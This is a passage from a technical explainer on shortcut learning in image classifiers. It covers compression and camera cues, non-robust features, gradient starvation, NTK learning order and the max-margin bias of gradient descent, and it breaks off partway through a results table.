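The way an image file is saved can provide a cue that is not obviously artificial. Most photographs are stored as JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) defined 22 JPEG settings by combining eleven quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two ways of storing colour. They randomly assigned one setting to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each training set, they compressed a chosen share of the images with their class's setting and the rest with random settings, then trained a ResNet-50 on the set.

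The compression setting is a much weaker cue than a pixel. With 22 settings for 1,000 classes, about 45 classes share each setting. Even if every image had the setting of its class, guessing from the setting alone would be right only about 2% of the time, so the network still needed the content of the picture. A weak link between class and setting made no noticeable difference to accuracy on the original test images, but accuracy fell as the link became strong. Accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training images, so an ordinary test, which uses images from the same source as the training set, would have hidden the decline.

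Stojnić and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the JPEG setting from the outputs of successive blocks of layers. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, the setting became easier to predict up to the third of five blocks, then harder as the deeper layers discarded it. In a network trained with a strong link between setting and class, it kept getting easier to predict through the last block. This network also became better at registering resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. Training had apparently made it more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general, not only to compression.

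Networks pick up some of these cues even when nobody plants them. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 networks that other groups had already trained. They covered 95% of each image so that the subject of the photograph wouldn't reveal the camera. For every network trained to match images with captions, a simple classifier using the network's outputs could still identify the camera's maker from nine options more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. For some of these networks, it was right more than 30% of the time.

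A network can record which camera took a photo without its answers depending on that information. To test for such dependence, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. In image search tests, the pairs let them change which camera had taken the wrong candidates while keeping the subjects the same. Stojnić and colleagues found that this changed the success rate of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet by 3.5 percentage points. The equivalent change in JPEG settings made a difference of 2.7 points. These effects are small compared with those of a planted cue, which is consistent with the weak link between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet.

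Stojnić and colleagues tested whether networks are influenced by camera settings because those settings correlate with the subject of the photograph. They selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from the web, in which the correlation was strong, weak or at its usual level. The networks trained on the strongly correlated set were the most affected by camera settings and the worst at recognising objects. It was less clear whether they also encoded more information about the camera.

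### Images that look mislabelled

Planted borders and pixels fail as cues on ordinary images, which don't contain them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary images already contain cues that mean nothing to people but still help a network classify new images correctly. They started from adversarial examples, which are images with a small change calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. This calculation carries back-propagation down to the pixels, then changes them instead of the weights.

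"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that began with a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the normal way. The researchers altered each training image slightly until this network assigned it to the next class on the list, then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, was labelled "frog", though to a person it was still plainly a dog. Every label in the new dataset therefore looked wrong. The researchers trained a new network on these images alone, from random starting weights, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

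The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. All the training images labeled "frog" were pictures of dogs with small alterations. Relying on the visible animals would have lowered the network's test accuracy, because it would have called an ordinary dog a frog. So the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real frog pictures and predict the label there. In a second version, the researchers chose each new label at random, so that the visible object carried almost no information about the label, and accuracy rose to 63.3%. On a nine-class selection of ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 64.4% in the first version and 87.9% in the second.

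Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, and define them for two classes with labels y = +1 and −1. A feature f is any function of the image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

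E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images but stops predicting it after small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. The loss on ordinary images is computed without those changes, so it rewards robust and non-robust features alike. Unlike a planted pixel, non-robust features make a network more accurate on new images from the same source. They can cause errors when the fine detail changes, whether through an attack or for a more ordinary reason.

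### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper in 2019, with replies from Ilyas and colleagues. One concern was that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features, from which the new network could have learned a little of what a frog looks like. Gabriel Goh tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* and found some leakage in the version with random labels, but none in the version that moved each class to the next. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had built the second version to avoid this problem. The 43.7% figure, which comes from that version, is therefore the safer of the two.

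Eric Wallace offered a different explanation in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. The labels matched the first network's predictions on the altered images, so perhaps the second network was copying the first, and would have done so from any set of its errors. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes, then collected the training images it misclassified and labelled them with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

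The reply to the copying objection was that the effect also appeared when the two networks had different architectures. The second network therefore could not have been reproducing the first one's weights, and had to be learning features from the images. If those features were useless on ordinary photographs, copying them would not have produced a useful classifier. This reply seems correct but incomplete. Wallace's result shows that a trained network's wrong labels carry a good deal of information, and that an adversarial attack is only one way to extract it.

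In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran objected to the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. Networks trained on these examples, with the same kind of wrong labels, learned nothing that worked on ordinary images, so some adversarial changes are quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and said their argument required only that some of the changes consist of useful features. Nakkiran's examples don't contradict this weaker claim, which is the one that matters for shortcuts.

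A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), questioned how widely useful non-robust features are. It found that they were of little use to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, whereas robust features remained useful. On this view, the usefulness of non-robust features depends less on the images than on the training method, but ordinary image classifiers are trained by the method that makes these features useful, which is lowering a loss on labelled images.

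## Why the easier cue is learned first

Networks relied on planted marks instead of objects partly because of the order in which they learned the cues. A cue with large input values changes the output a lot from the first training step. Once that cue predicts most of the labels, the images it predicts well have little further effect on the weights. A linear model with no hidden layers is enough to follow this process exactly.

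### A linear model with one large input

The linear model of Puli and colleagues, which came up earlier as an example of memorisation, takes inputs of the form

x = (10a, y, δ)

The label y is +1 or −1 and is also the core feature. The shortcut is 10a, where a is +1 or −1 and equals y 90% of the time. The 298 noise numbers, δ, have a standard deviation of 1. In the animal example, y = +1 could mean a cow and a = +1 could mean grass.

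The output is a weighted sum of these numbers:

f(x) = 10a · w₁ + y · w₂ + (noise numbers times their weights)

A positive output means "cow", so the margin m is y · f(x), and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Puli and colleagues chose the factor of 10 so that training would learn the shortcut first, as it often does in practice. The example therefore shows what happens when a cue is large, but it doesn't explain why a meadow or a scanner mark would act as a large cue in a real network.

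### The first step

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and call the rate at which raising a weight would lower the loss the pull on that weight. For a single example, the pull is 1 − p times the input number, with a plus sign if that number points to the correct label and a minus sign if it points to the wrong one. All weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 on every example. Averaged over the training set, the pulls are

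shortcut weight: 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 4

core weight: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

A gradient step of size ε raises the shortcut's weight by 4ε and the core feature's weight by 0.5ε. The model then multiplies each weight by its input again, so the shortcut's contribution to the output changes by 40ε and the core feature's by 0.5ε. The shortcut therefore changes the output 80 times as much, although it is the less reliable cue.

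For a shortcut of size B, the ratio is B²(2ρ − 1). Size is squared because it scales both the gradient on the shortcut's weight and the effect of that weight on the output, while reliability affects only the gradient. At ρ = 0.9, a shortcut outweighs a perfectly reliable core feature of size 1 if B is above about 1.12. Even a shortcut that is wrong in 40% of examples (ρ = 0.6) does so if B is above about 2.24. A cue can also be large because it covers many pixels. A hundred inputs that each carry the shortcut at size 1 have the same effect as one input of size 10.

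The noise hardly matters at this stage. Across 1,000 examples, a noise feature matches the label about half the time, so its contributions mostly cancel and the gradient on its weight is typically only about 0.016 in size.

After ten steps of size 0.01, the shortcut contributes about 1.7 to the output and the core feature about 0.03. The loss on majority examples has fallen from 0.69 to 0.16. On minority examples it has risen to 1.84, because the shortcut now pushes the model confidently towards the wrong answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly proves that when the shortcut is frequent and stronger than the core feature, training has an early period in which the expected loss is below ln 2, the loss from a 50/50 guess, for the majority group and above it for the minority. Several remedies use this gap to find minority images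 without group labels.

### What is left for the core feature

The shortcut's contribution doesn't grow forever. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the class the shortcut points to. While the core weight is still close to zero, each step changes the shortcut's contribution by

ε · B² · (ρ − q)

so the growth stops when q reaches ρ. At ρ = 0.9, the model then gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on majority examples and 0.1 on minority examples. The pull on the core weight is now

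0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

or 2ρ(1 − ρ) in general, down from 0.5 at the start. Half of it comes from the minority tenth of the examples. The other half comes from the majority, which is nine times larger but already has most of its loss removed. For the shortcut weight, these two halves have opposite signs and cancel, which is why it stops moving.

The size of the shortcut affects how soon the gradient on the core weight shrinks, and the agreement rate determines how much it shrinks. The last column of the table shows how many steps of size 0.01 it would take before the core feature influences the output as much as the shortcut does, assuming unlimited examples and no noise inputs. Until then, the model gets every minority example wrong.

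| Agreement rate | Pull on the core weight at the start | Pull once the shortcut is fitted | Steps until the core feature catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 | about 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.095 | about 2,400 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.020 | about 16,000 |

As ρ approaches 1, the gradient on the core weight vanishes, because fewer minority examples contribute to it and the shortcut fits the majority more closely. At ρ = 1, no finite weight on the shortcut is optimal, so its margin keeps growing. The gradient on the core weight keeps shrinking towards zero, even though the core feature always predicts the label correctly.

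In this idealised version, the model eventually relies more on the core feature than on the spurious cue, because no other input lets it classify the minority examples correctly. In the actual run, the model instead memorised those examples through the noise inputs.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. When a network can already classify an example using one feature, that example contributes little to the gradient, so the network learns little about its other features. In the linear model, this smaller contribution is the drop from 0.5 to 0.18.

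One experiment demonstrated this reliance on the easier cue with two classes of points in a plane and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, even though its boundary passed very close to the points. Training for longer, penalising large weights and changing the architecture or the optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

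The formal definition uses the strength sᵢ of a feature i and the network's response zⱼ* to another feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

so making one feature stronger leaves the network responding less to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens to the weaker of two features when the same examples contain both. The proof covers two classes, cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. It also assumes that the overlap between the features is small. Strictly, the theorem concerns the end of training, while the explanation concerns the gradient along the way. A core feature could be late without being weak in the finished network.

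The early slowdown doesn't depend on cross-entropy, although Pezeshki and colleagues present starvation as something to expect with that loss. If the linear model instead minimises half the squared difference between output and label, the pull on the core weight falls from 1 to 0.36 once the shortcut is fitted, which is the same 64% drop.

Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment from earlier work about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could learn chess, but it typically learns to follow the arrows instead. The loss is then close to zero, so the positions provide almost no gradient for learning chess. They argue that learning the arrows is harmless in itself and that the problem is that the network doesn't also learn chess. If every future position also had an arrow, this gradient starvation could even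 help by keeping the network from fitting weaker patterns that are only accidents of the training set.

### Learning speed and the neural tangent kernel

With squared error, there is an exact formula for how fast a very wide network learns each pattern in its training data. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined as a table with one entry for every pair of images:

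K(x, x′) = Σ over all weights w of ∂f(x)/∂w · ∂f(x′)/∂w

The entry measures how much a small training step on image x′ changes the output for image x, relative to the step size and the error on x′.

In the linear model, K(x, x′) is the dot product of the two inputs, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Leaving out the noise, K is 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 for two cows on grass, and 10 × (−10) + 1 × 1 = −99 for a cow on grass and a cow on sand. A training step that raises the cow score of one cow on grass therefore raises it for all other cows on grass, and lowers it by almost as much for cows on sand.

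The next step is to find the table's eigenvectors. Each one is a pattern that assigns a number to every training image, such that training towards the pattern changes the outputs in proportion to the pattern itself. The factor of proportion is the eigenvalue λ. If the outputs start at zero, the error that remains along pattern i after t small steps is

(error along pattern i at the start) × e^(−ελᵢt)

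Lim and colleagues use this equation to explain why a network learns some components of its output sooner than others. It learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, and how fast it learns one pattern does not affect how fast it learns the others.

The linear model has two main patterns. The first is almost exactly the shortcut, and the second is roughly what remains of the label after subtracting the part that the shortcut predicts. Their eigenvalues are 100.6 and 0.36, respectively, for a loss averaged over the examples. At the start, about 64% of the squared error lies along the first pattern and 36% along the second. By the time training has reduced the error along the first to 1% of its initial size, more than 98% of the error along the second remains.

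The core feature predicts every label, but it is starved because the shortcut makes most of the same predictions, and the model fits those through the shortcut. Only the second pattern separates the two cues, and the model learns it 281 times more slowly than the first. Each noise input has an eigenvalue of about 1, so the model also fits chance agreements between noise and labels sooner than it fits the second pattern.

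Jacot and colleagues showed that the table stays constant during training if the layers are infinitely wide, so the equation is exact for squared error. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that finite networks learn patterns in the same order if they are wide enough and have enough training data. Patterns with small eigenvalues take longer to learn and need more examples and wider networks.

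Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for linear networks trained on clustered data. A cluster produces a larger eigenvalue if it contains more of the images or its centre lies further from zero. Majority groups contain most of the images, so the direction they share, such as a watery background, tends to have a large eigenvalue. In two-layer convolutional networks, the researchers found that the components with the largest eigenvalues responded to the background in Waterbirds. In CelebA, those components responded more to the edges of the face or the background than to the hair.

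Ordinary networks have limited width, and their tables change during training. A fixed table is an especially poor approximation when a network has to build a feature that is almost absent from its starting weights. Core features in photographs are probably often like this, since no single pixel is enough to identify a beak.

### A label that no single input reveals

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network that does build such a feature. SGD trains both layers together on the cross-entropy loss. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers: +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label at rate ρ. The remaining numbers are random.

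| First number | Second number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own, because whichever value a number takes, half the inputs with that value have the label +1 and half have −1. On average, training therefore does not push a linear model towards using either number. To detect the XOR, a network needs hidden units that combine the two. For example, a unit with weights of +1 and −1 gives a positive output when the first number is +1 and the second is −1, and zero in the other three cases. A network can solve the task with four units of this kind.

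In a unit with random starting weights, the component of the weight vector along such a combination is typically only about 1/√d of the vector's length. The gradient increases this component roughly in proportion to its current size, so progress is slow at first. But the third number, the shortcut, agrees with the label on average, so the gradient pushes every unit substantially towards using it from the start.

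Training then goes through three phases. In the first, very short phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight, changing sign if necessary. After this, an active unit pushes the answer in the direction the shortcut indicates.

In the second phase, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR combination can also grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses it yet, but the constant push behind it is about √d times smaller. By the end of this phase, the network's answer matches the third number on nearly every input.

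The last phase takes up most of the training. The majority inputs now have large margins, so their gradients shrink and the shortcut weights grow more slowly. The change per step is approximately

(learning rate) × (shortcut weight) × (ρ − q)

where q is again the probability given to the class that the shortcut indicates. The factor in brackets is the same as in the linear model. Meanwhile, the growing margins suppress the XOR combination exponentially. This is gradient starvation in a network that is free to learn new features.

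LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem bounds the network's accuracy after a number of steps proportional to (log d)/(learning rate), or slightly fewer, depending on the size of the starting weights. With high probability, accuracy is then at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for some positive constant C, so the two accuracies tend to 1 and 0 as d grows. Earlier work had shown that a network of this kind learns the XOR in the same number of steps, up to small factors, when there is no shortcut. Every batch consists of new examples, so memorisation does not cause the low accuracy on the minority group.

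The theorem requires the minority's share of the data to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. The proof relies on the shortcut weights growing throughout the last phase, but they stop growing when q reaches ρ, which would happen too early with a larger minority. This condition rules out a fixed agreement rate such as 0.9, however large d becomes. The theorem describes the network at a particular time, so it doesn't prove that the XOR would stay unlearned if training continued.

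For fixed agreement rates, the evidence is preliminary but more encouraging. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with d = 100. When the minority was large enough, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several units learned the XOR at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly, although the shortcut remained in other units.

They also analysed a simplified version with a single representative unit. Once the shortcut has settled, the XOR component grows at a rate of

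2ρ(1 − ρ) · ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The first part of this expression is the pull on the core weight in the linear model, 0.18 at ρ = 0.9. The whole rate is about 0.40 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.09 at ρ = 0.99, so the XOR takes roughly four times as long to emerge at ρ = 0.99, or somewhat longer because it must also overtake a larger shortcut. The theorem and the simulations are consistent if a strong shortcut mainly delays the XOR, and the delay outlasts the training run when minority examples are very rare.

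Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already observed several of these effects in *Complexity Matters*, which used similar data with more complicated core features. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, and networks kept the shortcut after learning the core feature. Learning did not always happen in separate phases, first the shortcut and then the core feature, which fits the slow early growth of the XOR component.

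The choice of optimiser can affect how much a model relies on the shortcut. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared SGD with Adam, a popular optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, on the type of data that Qiu and colleagues had designed. Models trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple shortcut, while those trained with Adam learned more of the core feature and scored higher on the test set. The linear model suggests one reason. Adam's first step would move both weights by about the same amount, so the shortcut's contribution would change 10 times as much as the core feature's instead of 80 times. But the same scaling would also enlarge the steps on the noise weights, and Adam made no difference in Pezeshki and colleagues' two-dimensional example, so its advantage probably depends on the data.

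### Colour before digit

Image classifiers also learn the easier cue first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on a version of Colored-MNIST in which the digit always determines the label and the colour matches the label 90% of the time. The networks learned colour rapidly early in training, and the digit became dominant only later.

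Li and colleagues measured reliance on colour by comparing the network's answers on pairs of images. When the digits belonged to the same class but had different colours, they counted how often the network gave different answers. When the colours matched but the digits belonged to different classes, they counted how often it gave the same answer. The average of these two error rates is the shortcut bias, which is 1 for a network that uses only colour and 0 for one that uses only the digit.

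Colour accounts for 25.4% of the pixel variation between images, compared with 16.6% for the class of the digit. For a two-layer network, Li and colleagues prove that the patterns with the largest NTK eigenvalues lie close to the directions in which the images vary most, provided that those directions stand out clearly enough. This links the order of learning to the variation in the images, which a researcher can measure before training.

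Adding random noise to the pixels increased the shortcut bias, although the noise contained no information about the label. Li and colleagues explain this with a result about random matrices. If a pattern has strength β and the noise has strength σ, the squared overlap between the true pattern and the one that can be recovered from noisy data is 1 − σ²/β² when β is greater than σ, and practically zero otherwise. Suppose colour has a strength of 2 and the digit 1.2. At a noise level of 1, the overlaps are 0.75 for colour and 0.31 for the digit. At a noise level of 1.2, they are 0.64 and zero. Noise can thus hide the weaker pattern completely while leaving most of the stronger one. (The theorem adds noise to the table of similarities between images, which is only an approximation of adding it to the pixels.)

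In one comparison, smaller batches modestly reduced the shortcut bias. A network trained on the full dataset at every step and one trained in batches of 128 both reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On test images from the same source, they scored 97.10% and 98.06% respectively. A network that used only colour would have scored about 90%, so both had learned a good deal about the digits. Even if all their errors were on minority images, they classified at least 71% and 81% of those correctly. Smaller batches also mean more updates in each pass through the data, which could account for part of the difference.

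This doesn't contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem about SGD. Their proof requires batches much larger than the number of inputs, which average out most of the randomness that Li and colleagues consider helpful.

Li and colleagues' theory of batch size treats training as an evolutionary game. Each image is a player that can push the weights towards either the core feature or the shortcut. Its payoff is the drop in its own loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads to more images at the next step. Under certain conditions on how far training has progressed, full-batch gradient descent leads every image to the shortcut strategy, while training on random batches leads every image to the core strategy. Random grouping helps because some batches contain many images that follow the core strategy, and those images reinforce one another.

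These results assume that the network already contains two subnetworks with no neurons in common, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. They also assume squared error, and that connections between the subnetworks have little effect in the long run. To check the first assumption, Li and colleagues froze a trained network and retrained its last layer twice, once to predict the digit class and once to predict the colour. Of the 32 neurons feeding into that layer, the digit task used three and the colour task used one other neuron.

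This is weaker support than it seems, because the retraining included a penalty that favours using few neurons, and separate neurons near the output can still share all the layers below them. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations are better evidence, because their units divided into separate XOR and shortcut groups without such a penalty. But those networks had only two layers, and the division emerged during training, while the game theory requires it to exist from an early stage.

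## Why the cue still dominates at zero training error

A model that learns the shortcut first can still depend on it after fitting every training example. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model to a loss of about a billionth, and it still got most minority test examples wrong. The core feature predicts every training label in their setup, so a model that used it alone could also have brought the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Gradient descent kept changing the weights after the last training error was gone, but those changes did not remove the dependence on the shortcut. Knowing which of the many perfect fits gradient descent moves toward, and how fast, helps explain this.

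### Margins and the max-margin solution

Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. This means no finite set of weights minimizes the loss, so training keeps enlarging them. Doubling the weights doesn't change the model's answers, which depend only on the proportions between the weights, called the direction of the weight vector.

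One direction has a special role. The max-margin solution is the set of weights that solves

minimise w₁² + w₂² + … subject to y · f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example

The sum of squares is the squared length of the weight vector. Equivalently, among all weight vectors of the same length, this one has the largest margin on its worst training example.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss converges to this direction whenever some linear model can classify all the training examples correctly. After t steps the weights are

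w(t) = ŵ · ln t + a remainder

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder grows far more slowly than ln t. The starting weights make no difference to the limit, and neither does the step size if it is small enough. The loss contains no term for the length of the weights, so this preference comes from the optimiser and the shape of the loss.

An example with a large margin m affects the weight update in proportion to about e⁻ᵐ, so an example with a margin of 5 has about 148 times the effect of one with a margin of 10. Late in training, the few examples with the smallest margins therefore determine nearly every update, and the updates increase those margins.

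The weights' direction converges very slowly to the max-margin direction. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance from the max-margin direction falls only as 1/ln t, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a period when the weights grow while their direction slowly rotates.

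The theorem is about linear models. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) cites an extension to deep networks without non-linear functions, but these are far from image classifiers. Soudry and colleagues also warned that other optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to different solutions, though Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam has a similar bias toward max-margin solutions.

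At first sight, the theorem makes the puzzle harder. Without its noise inputs, the linear model has only two constraints:

majority examples: w₂ + 10w₁ ≥ 1

minority examples: w₂ − 10w₁ ≥ 1

Let w₁ be the weight on the shortcut and w₂ the weight on the core feature. Adding the two lines shows that w₂ must be at least 1, so the shortest solution is w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 0 at any agreement rate below 1. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used this case to show that a shortcut's correlation with the label isn't enough to make a max-margin classifier rely on it.

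### The cost of memorising the exceptions

Puli and colleagues used noise inputs to represent the detail that real images contain besides the two cues. After 50,000 passes through the data, their model had memorised the minority training examples through this noise. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, and about 30% of those where it didn't.

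Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the max-margin solution itself relies on the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. The proof builds a classifier that ignores the core feature. A small weight on the shortcut is enough to classify the majority correctly. For the minority, the classifier multiplies each training example's noise pattern by its label, adds up the results, and uses a scaled copy of the sum as its noise weights. Each minority example matches its own pattern in the sum, which contributes an amount proportional to the number of inputs, d. Any other example matches the sum only by chance, which contributes an amount that grows as √d. With enough inputs, the classifier can therefore correct the exceptions with little effect on the other examples.

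Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 100 of them exceptions, and 10,000 noise inputs. The shortcut has size 10, so a weight of 0.1 gives the majority a margin of 1 and adds 0.01 to the squared length. The same weight gives each exception a margin of −1, so the noise has to contribute 2 to raise it to 1. This adds about 100 × 2²/10,000 = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Using the core feature alone requires a squared length of 1. Memorising a little of every example allows a smaller core weight, but the total is still about 0.09. The max-margin solution therefore relies mostly on the shortcut and memorises the exceptions.

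The theorem requires that exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, that the number of inputs is large compared with the number of exceptions, and that the shortcut is large enough. Under these conditions, the shortcut contributes more to the output than the core feature, with high probability, and accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. A corollary shows that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples, if exceptions are rare enough.

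The experiment, however, falls outside those conditions. It had about 100 exceptions and only 298 noise inputs, so memorising the exceptions requires large weights. By a standard approximation for random inputs, the shortest perfect classifier that relies on the shortcut at least as much as on the core feature has a squared length of about 1.6, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the core feature alone. The max-margin solution for those data should therefore get nearly all minority test examples right. The failure after 50,000 passes probably occurred because training was still far from that solution, or because the optimiser tends towards a different one. Puli and colleagues also ran a version with 800 inputs and a very weak penalty on large weights, which should bring the result close to the max-margin solution. Test accuracy was about 50%, which matches the approximation. Training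 can therefore fail because memorisation makes the max-margin solution a bad one, but it can also fail when that solution is good.

Nagarajan and colleagues found a version of the memorisation argument that applies to image data without separate noise inputs. They computed many random features from MNIST digits, enough for a linear model to separate low digits from high ones, and measured the length of the max-margin weight vector. The length increased with the number of training images, perhaps because larger sets contain more unusual digits. Classifying only the minority images by their digits therefore takes much smaller weights than classifying all the images that way. The max-margin classifier can use the shortcut for the majority and the digit features mainly for the minority.

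They call this difference in length a geometric skew. If r is the length needed for the minority images divided by the length needed for all images, and the shortcut is +1 or −1, the max-margin weight on the shortcut satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ shortcut weight ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an image's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any image whose margin was 1. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. As the agreement rate rises, the minority shrinks and r falls, which matches the steady loss of accuracy Nagarajan and colleagues measured on test digits with the shortcut reversed.

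The max-margin solution can put positive weight on the shortcut and still classify every test example correctly, as Puli and colleagues show with an example. The geometric skew explains why the shortcut gets any weight, and their theorem identifies cases in which it outweighs the core feature.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tinted most photographs in a cats-and-dogs dataset blue and a minority green, with no relation between tint and animal. When they tinted all test photographs green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. Comparing colours with labels would not have revealed this failure, which they traced to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

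### A shortcut that fades too slowly

In the case with no noise inputs, the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, but training doesn't remove the shortcut's contribution to the output. Late in training, this contribution settles where the pulls from the majority and the minority cancel:

½ · ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The shortcut's contribution comes to 1.10 at ρ = 0.9 and 2.30 at ρ = 0.99, while the core feature's contribution grows as ln t. The shortcut's share of the output therefore tends to zero at the slow rate that Soudry and colleagues found, and only because the core feature's contribution keeps growing.

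Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They proved that, for a range of simple tasks without a geometric skew, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's shrinks as 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that increases with the agreement rate ρ and is zero at ρ = 0.5. The model starts relying on the shortcut in its first training steps, and the gradients late in training are too small to correct this quickly.

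To separate the two skews in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one where the shortcut agreed with the label and one where it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until there were ten for every disagreeing copy. Duplicates add no new constraints, so a max-margin classifier would be the same with or without them. But a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut after training on the set with duplicates. Geometry could not explain the difference, since the two datasets contained the same distinct images. The CIFAR-10 version had only 5,000 distinct images, so its overall accuracy was low.

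Training for longer is therefore a poor remedy. It works in the simplest case, but each halving of the shortcut's share requires squaring the number of training steps. When memorising is easy, even unlimited training produces a classifier that relies on the shortcut.

### Training for equal margins

A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin, but one that also uses the shortcut has larger margins on the majority than on the minority, unless something else makes up the difference. Puli and colleagues turned this into a second theorem, proving that if their linear model has fewer inputs than training examples and the same positive margin on every example, then its weights on the shortcut and all the noise inputs are exactly zero. A weight on the shortcut would make the two groups' margins differ, and there are too few noise inputs to even them out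 across all the examples. This no longer holds when there are more inputs than examples, because the noise inputs can then even out the margins in many ways.

Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, however large it already is. Puli and colleagues proposed four losses, which they call margin control, that instead penalise a margin once it passes some threshold. One of them replaces the margin m in the cross-entropy formula with

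m · (1 − σ(m/T))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and T is a constant that the engineer chooses. The damped value rises to a maximum of 0.278T, at a margin of 1.278T, and then falls, so the loss is lowest when every margin is at that point. Another follows cross-entropy up to a threshold and then mirrors it, so that the loss climbs again. The remaining two add a penalty on large outputs, either λ · ln(1 + f(x)²) or λ · f(x)². Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed the squared penalty as a treatment for gradient starvation, under the name spectral decoupling.

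On the linear task, margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes. It did the same for a two-layer network with 200 hidden units, whereas ordinary training left that network below 40% after 40,000 passes. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the image benchmarks. For the columns marked "groups known", the researchers used group labels on a validation set to choose the training settings and when to stop. For the other columns, they had only the class labels.

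| Loss | CelebA, groups known | CelebA, groups unknown | Waterbirds, groups known | Waterbirds, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
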